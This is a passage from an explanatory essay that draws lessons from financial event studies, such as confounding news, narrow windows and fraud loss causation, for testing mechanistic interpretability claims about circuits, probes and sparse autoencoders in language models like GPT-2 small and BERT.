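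Long windows are a problem even with random dates, because shares earn a positive return on average and the errors add up instead of cancelling out. If the market returns 6% a year more than a safe investment and the estimated beta is too high by 0.1, then after three years the shares will appear to have lost 1.8% because of the event. One well-known study found that companies lost 4% in the three years after a merger, so an error of this size could account for almost half of that loss.

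Synthetic controls don't fully solve the problem of long windows either. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu tested them using contests in which several companies tried to buy the same target. The losing bidders show roughly what would have happened to the winner without the merger. Against this benchmark, the usual models did badly over long periods, and support for synthetic controls was weak. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu conclude that when a natural comparison group like this exists, it is far better than any model.

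### Why a narrow window isn't enough

One way to deal with other news is to make the window so short that other news is unlikely to arrive in it. Economists who study the Federal Reserve, for example, often use the 30 minutes around an interest-rate announcement. They use the change in market interest rates during that half-hour to measure how much the announcement surprised investors, and relate this to changes in share prices or other outcomes.

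Casini and McCloskey (2025), in *Identification, Estimation and Inference in High-Frequency Event Study Regressions*, prove that a narrow window isn't sufficient. The event also has to dominate everything else that happens in the window. A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose that the change in interest rates, $D$, is the sum of the Federal Reserve's surprise, $e$, and the effect of unrelated news, $z$. Share prices, $Y$, respond to interest rates with strength $\beta$ and to the unrelated news directly with strength $\gamma$:

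$$D = e + z, \qquad Y = \beta D + \gamma z$$

If $e$ and $z$ are independent, a regression of $Y$ on $D$ gives, on average,

$$\beta + \gamma\,\frac{\sigma_z^2}{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_z^2}$$

where $\sigma_e^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$ are the variances of the surprise and the other news. If the surprise has nine times the variance of the other news, the error is $0.1\gamma$. If the two variances are equal, it is $0.5\gamma$. Only their ratio matters. A shorter window helps if it removes other news while keeping the whole surprise. But if the Federal Reserve's decision has leaked, much of the surprise may already be in prices before the window opens, and the ratio can be poor even in a window of a few minutes.

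Casini and McCloskey also require that the effect of the surprise doesn't depend on the other news. A rate rise that lowers share prices more because traders are already nervous about a bank failure would violate this condition. It would be hard to say how much of the fall the rate rise caused, even with perfect information about what happened and when.

Casini and McCloskey's practical check uses days without an announcement to estimate how much other news usually arrives in the same window. For a well-known 2018 study of how the Federal Reserve affects interest rates, they find that the surprise probably dominates other news enough in both a 30-minute and a one-day window. The method is much less reliable when researchers relate the same 30-minute surprise to a month's change in economists' growth forecasts. A month contains a lot of other news, and Casini and McCloskey think this is why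 some of these studies find effects opposite to those standard theory predicts.

### How much of the loss did the fraud cause?

Courts require investors who sue over fraud to show that it caused them an actual loss. In a 2005 case against Dura Pharmaceuticals, the Supreme Court decided that investors can't recover money merely because a false statement had inflated the price when they bought, since they might have sold while the price was still too high and lost nothing. An expert who estimates damages also has to separate the loss the fraud caused from losses with other causes.

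An event study can't separate an event's effect on a price from the effects of other causes. In their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Brav and Heaton give the example of a −4% price move, which could be −2.5% from fraud and −1.5% from something else, or −5% from fraud and +1% from something else. The abnormal return is the same in both cases. They say that no fully reliable, mathematically precise method exists to tell these cases apart.

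Experts therefore have to use other evidence, and some judges have rejected the results as "a judgment call as to confounding information without any methodological underpinning". Brav and Heaton think these judges expect too much and recommend letting both sides present several kinds of evidence. An expert can check whether the price moved within minutes of the disclosure or hours later, estimate what the company's other news that day was worth, or look at how shares reacted when other companies made similar disclosures. Each can make an alternative cause less plausible, though dividing the price move among the causes will still involve judgement.

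When the possible causes of a price move can't be separated, the outcome of a court case may depend on which side has the burden of proof. The shares of Catalyst Pharmaceutical Partners rose by 42% on the day of an allegedly misleading press release and fell by 42% on the day of the correction. These moves were clearly unusual even without a statistical test, but the company argued that other statements in the same two publications had caused them. At that stage of the case, the company had to prove that the alleged fraud had not affected the price, and the court found its evidence insufficient. The same uncertainty would have counted against the shareholders if they had needed to prove that the alleged fraud had affected the price.

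A false statement can also cause a loss without moving the price on the day the company makes it. Suppose investors expect good results and the company reports them, but the true results are bad. The abnormal return that day will be close to zero, although the truth might have lowered the price by 10%. A federal appeals court recognised this in a case against Vivendi, saying that a statement can cause inflation "not simply by adding it to a stock, but by maintaining it". Shareholders then have to infer the effect of the lie from the fall in price on the day the truth comes out, and other news that day may have contributed to the fall.

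## What tests should an explanation of a model's behaviour pass?

In an event study, a financial economist has to predict the normal return, look for other news and find out how often the method gives false alarms before crediting a price move to an event. These steps guard against mistakes like those interpretability researchers can make when they credit a behaviour to part of a network, so each step suggests a test for their explanations.

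| In an event study | In a neural network | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the return without the event | Compare with a matched prompt that differs only in what needs explaining | Crediting a part with something that would have happened anyway |
| Repeat the analysis on ordinary days | Repeat it on random parts, or on a network with random weights | Trusting a method that finds something everywhere |
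| Rule out other news in the window | Check whether removing the part damages other tasks | Mistaking general damage for a specific cause |
| Average over many companies | Use many varied prompts and report the spread | Relying on a few unusual cases |
| Fix the window before looking at returns | Fix the hypothesis before looking at the test results | Picking the best of many chance results |

### The comparison decides what gets explained

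The measured effect of a part of a model depends on what the experimenter puts in its place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this with a tiny transformer that computes what share of the letters so far are "x". Researchers know exactly how it works because they compiled it from a short program instead of training it.

This model uses one of its connections only for information about each letter's position, which is the same for every input. Overwriting the connection with its value from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and a search that works this way leaves it out of the circuit. Setting the connection to zero destroys the information, so a search that uses zeros includes it.

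Miller and colleagues showed that three automatic search methods all found the right circuit in such models when the methods and the answer key replaced removed parts of the model with the same kind of value. Earlier researchers had concluded that all three methods missed part of the circuit, but their answer key assumed the removed parts were replaced with zeros, while the methods used values from other prompts.

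Both circuits are correct answers to different questions. For the sentences about Mary and John, Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros to find out how GPT-2 small predicts that a name comes next, and averages to find out how it chooses between the names. An explanation should therefore specify which comparison it covers, such as "Mary" over "John".

### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain areas whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many tiny areas without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

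Suppose a researcher tests whether each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads matters for a task, using a 5% significance level, when in fact none does. About seven heads will pass anyway (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%. Testing the model's 36,864 MLP neurons in the same way would give about 1,840 false findings.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 144 heads then has to pass at the 0.035% level, which keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect, so researchers who screen many parts often prefer to limit the expected share of false findings among those they report. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists methods for screening thousands of neurons among the contributions statisticians could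 still make to interpretability.

Correcting for the number of tests would have removed the false finding in the salmon study, but it doesn't remove all false findings. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Maxime Méloux and co-authors call a result a dead salmon if a method returns an explanation based on a mechanism that the system is known to lack. They looked for such results with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. Their main network was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

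They trained a probe on each layer of BERT to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones, then did the same on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. If $T$ is the probe's accuracy on the real network and $B$ is the number of random ones, the test is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least } T}{B + 1}$$

This test ranks the real network among random ones, just as the event-study test ranks the event day among a company's ordinary days. If 3 of the 100 random networks do at least as well as the real one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 4%. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, just under 5%, so a useful test needn't take much compute.

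The probes on the real BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer. They did not significantly beat the probes on random networks in any layer, though the later layers came closer. When the probes had to identify parts of speech instead, only the middle layers passed the comparison with random networks.

BERT may still have information about sentiment despite this result. Even a random network turns each word into a consistent pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn that "wonderful" tends to occur in positive reviews. Because a probe can beat random guessing using information that was already in the words, comparing BERT with random networks is a better way to show what training added.

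A model can pass this test. In Pythia-160M, a probe could predict a place's location from the input vectors for its name, explaining about 45% of the variance. When Méloux and co-authors kept those vectors but randomised the later layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model did significantly better than that in its final layers, so training had added something to the information already in the names.

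### Readable features without any learning

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activate the feature.

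In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for features of random networks as for features of trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. The descriptions therefore seem to depend largely on regularities in the text, which even a random network preserves.

In random networks, most features responded to one word or a few, however deep the layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract concepts. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models. A good description shows that a feature responds consistently to something, but not that the model learned the feature or uses it, so Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks.

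One can also randomise the tool instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders trained with one part frozen at its random starting values. When a probe used the five most useful features to recognise a concept, these autoencoders did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones.

### Circuits against random circuits

A network with random weights is of little use for testing a circuit for Mary and John, because it wouldn't prefer "Mary" in the first place. A better placebo is a random circuit in the same trained network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used this comparison as part of a set of formal tests for circuits. They began with three strict tests:

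- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts and lower on the other half. They allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining network should have no relationship to those of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

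The tests were applied to two circuits in compiled models, where the right answer is known, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (small model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming the next variable in a description of Python code (small model) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
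| Mary and John (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Despite these failures, both GPT-2 circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the circuit for years, and about a fifth of those in the circuit for Mary and John, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

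Passing is also weaker evidence than it looks. A circuit passes the equivalence test if the researcher finds no significant difference, which is more likely with a small sample of prompts and doesn't prove that there is no difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real failure. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scored 5 logits too high on half of the prompts and 5 too low on the rest would pass.

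Since 2024, researchers have extended this approach. Méloux and co-authors recommend testing probes, features and other kinds of explanation against random baselines, as well as circuits. The original tests assume that the researcher has one fixed circuit to test, but researchers often scan many candidates and revise them as results come in. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers estimates of uncertainty that remain valid when they do.

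### Does removing the part damage everything?

A model that fails at addition after an ablation may have become worse at everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task and two sets of school science questions.

For each prompt, they took the 10% of components with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of its prompts. If $D_{A}(B)$ is how far accuracy on task $A$ falls when task $B$'s circuit is ablated, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

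$$D_A(A) - \text{average of } D_A(B) \text{ over the other five tasks}$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 59 on average, then the addition circuit is no more a circuit for addition than the others are.

Li and Subramani did this with two methods of estimating effects, and for circuits made of individual MLP neurons as well as those made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks:

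| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, first method | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, second method | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, first method | 88.6% | 3.9% |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks varied little across prompts, but also across tasks. For most tasks, removing them did more damage than removing random sets of the same size and type. They would therefore pass a placebo test with random parts, and only comparing them with circuits for other tasks shows that they aren't specific to a task.

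This is probably because every task needs some of the same general-purpose parts. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. With the first method, circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23%, so the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task.

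Neuron circuits were specific, but few of the neurons recurred across prompts. Removing those that did recur usually did a lot of damage. An explanation in terms of neurons might therefore need a small common core and a long list of other neurons that changes with the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits.

One exception was that ablating the neuron circuit for the Mary and John task had no effect on that task. Another was that the heads and MLP blocks found only in the addition circuit were fairly specific to addition, since removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

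A lack of specificity can come from the model rather than the method. Li and Subramani point out that models may generalise well partly because they reuse the same operations for many tasks. Even so, a part that all tasks need can't explain what is distinctive about one of them.

### One score for many prompts

Interpretability researchers usually report an average over many prompts, which can hide large differences between them. The Mary and John circuit had a faithfulness of 87%, but when Miller and colleagues recalculated it with other reasonable methods, they got results from below 0% to above 100%. The score was higher when they ablated connections instead of whole heads, and lower when they ablated at every position in the sentence instead of only the positions outside the circuit.

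Faithfulness also depended on whether the average was taken before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so faithfulness is 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. In the real data, faithfulness on a few prompts was tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

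*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 348% for one circuit and 7% for another. A score above 100% means that the circuit behaves differently from the model, perhaps because it leaves out parts that work against the answer, so it isn't a sign of an especially good explanation.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) followed up this work by studying how much circuits vary with the prompts. They used three tasks and three models, and repeated the search on 100 resampled datasets for each. They made each resampled dataset by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, until it was the same size. A circuit that changes a lot between resampled datasets depends on which prompts happened to be in the original.

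The circuits changed a lot, including when the researchers reworded the prompts or altered the search settings. Much of the instability came from variation between prompts for the same task. In GPT-2 small, even the exact effect of patching a single connection varied widely from one prompt to the next. Faster methods that only estimate this effect added further noise.

Selecting connections by their measured effects makes the circuit depend even more on which prompts were sampled. Suppose a connection's effect averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts, and the circuit keeps every connection with a measured average above 0.10. With 100 prompts, the measured average has a standard error of 0.05, so the circuit will include this connection about half the time. A large model may have thousands of connections near the threshold. A list of the connections that appear in, say,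 90% of circuits found from resampled prompts would be more informative than a single circuit.

Adding prompts helps only if they are different enough. The usual Mary and John dataset fills 15 sentence templates with names, places and objects. If a part's effect varies with a standard deviation of $\tau$ between templates and $\sigma$ between sentences from the same template, the variance of its average over $n$ sentences is

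$$\frac{\tau^2}{15} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $\tau = 0.3$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1,000 sentences, the standard error is about 0.08. A researcher who treated the sentences as unrelated would calculate about 0.02. Adding more sentences from the same templates can't bring the standard error down to that level, just as adding more companies to an event study doesn't help if they all had their event on the same day.

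### Deciding what to test in advance

Testing a circuit on the same prompts used to find it tends to overstate its accuracy, because the search has adapted to those prompts. Li and Subramani avoided this by finding their circuits on 1,000 prompts and measuring accuracy on 200 others.

The same problem arises when researchers choose among settings. Suppose 20 versions of a method are equally good, and chance moves each version's score with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest of the 20 scores will be almost 4 points above the true value. Testing after every batch of data and stopping as soon as the result is significant also produces false findings. With five equal batches and a 5% threshold, the false-alarm rate is about 14%.

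Psychologists responded to similar problems by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this practice among the reforms interpretability could adopt, but exempts exploratory work. That exemption seems right, because researchers would have found hardly any of the features and circuits they now study if they had tested only what they already expected. But they need to say which results come from exploration and confirm the important ones on new prompts.

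### Matching the claim to the evidence

An explanation can pass every test and still claim too much. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their example of an association is a probe on a model's twelfth layer that classifies texts as positive or negative with 92% accuracy. This shows that sentiment can be read from the layer, but not that the model uses that information.

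To test the explanation by intervention, a researcher has to change the sentiment signal, for example by patching its values from cheerful reviews into the model's runs on gloomy ones. If the model's summaries of the gloomy reviews become more favourable on average, the signal affects them under the conditions tested, though other parts may too.

A counterfactual claim is about one particular case, for example that the model would have summarised this review unfavourably if the sentiment signal had been negative and everything else had stayed the same. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching can't settle such claims, because doing so first requires a model of what stays fixed when the signal changes.

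This requirement seems too strict for activations but right for concepts. If a researcher overwrites some activations and reruns the network on the same review, the result is exactly what the network would have produced with those values. It is much less clear what changing only the review's sentiment means, because the same activations may also carry information about its topic or formality. In that case, overwriting them changes the topic or formality too.

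Joshi and colleagues also checked how often the wording of published claims goes beyond the evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of each claim with the level of the method behind it. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method allows. A common example was calling a circuit found by patching "the circuit", which suggests that there is no other. Another was saying that a model "encodes" something when a probe had only detected it.

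The figure is rough because language models did most of the classification, and their agreement with one another was moderate (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). When Joshi and colleagues excluded cases that rested only on conventional phrases, the share fell to 47%. They stress that the study measures how readers could misunderstand the claims, not whether the findings are wrong.

### Where the comparison with finance fails

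An interpretability researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, and measure the effect of that change on that prompt with no margin of error. An economist studying how an announcement affected a share price cannot do this, because they never see what the share would have done without the announcement. Their estimate of the effect, the abnormal return, always includes the effect of the day's other news. The interpretability researcher needs statistics only when generalising to other prompts or comparing one part of the network with randomly chosen parts.

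Researchers can also observe everything that happens inside a network. If a circuit doesn't fully reproduce the model's behaviour, the difference must come from parts that researchers can list and measure, even if nobody yet understands what they do. In a market, by contrast, a price jump that no news explains may come from a private conversation that nobody recorded.

Changing individual parts of a network helps to distinguish explanations that fit equally well. Méloux and co-authors give the example of a tiny OR circuit in which parts A and B both copy the input, which is 0 or 1. Either part alone gives the right output for every input. Suppose the input is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1. The network outputs 1, but a circuit with only B would output 0, so that explanation is ruled out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the explanation that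 includes both. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which changes will distinguish the rival explanations.

Editing a network can also push its activations outside their normal range and open dormant pathways. Event studies don't have this problem because economists can't disturb the past prices they study. Miller and colleagues warn of abnormal activations especially when experimenters use zeros or random noise.

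The placebos also differ. An ordinary trading day comes from the same market as the event day, but a network with random weights is a different system from the trained one. It is a suitable baseline for measuring what training added, but less suitable for finding which layer added it. For that, one could randomise a single layer or use a copy from partway through training. Shuffling the labels on the prompts would show how well a probe can do when the labels are unrelated to the prompts. Each baseline tests for a different kind of false finding, so passing one doesn't rule out the others.

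### One claim, reworded

Someone might claim that head 9 of layer 9, one of the name movers, causes GPT-2 small to answer "Mary". The usual comparison prompts differ only in their names, so the claim has to be about why the model prefers one name to another.

Comparing this head with the others supports the claim. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues tested 144 heads by denoising, it ranked first. If it were no different from the rest, it would have had a 1 in 144 chance of doing so. Wang and colleagues had already identified it in 2022, so the later researchers didn't choose it because of its rank.

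It is still unclear whether the head is specific to this task. Rushing and Nanda saw similar heads moving names in ordinary text, so this one may well do the same. The prompts come from a small set of templates, and results for single sentences vary widely, so the claim should be about an average over sentences of this kind.

"Causes" is the weakest part of the claim. Noising this head did little damage, and neither did removing all three name movers, because backup heads compensated. The head is neither necessary for the answer nor its only cause. What the evidence supports is longer and less striking:

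In sentences like the one about Mary and John, restoring head 9 of layer 9 brings back more of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, on average, than restoring any other single head. When this head is missing, other heads can replace most of its effect.
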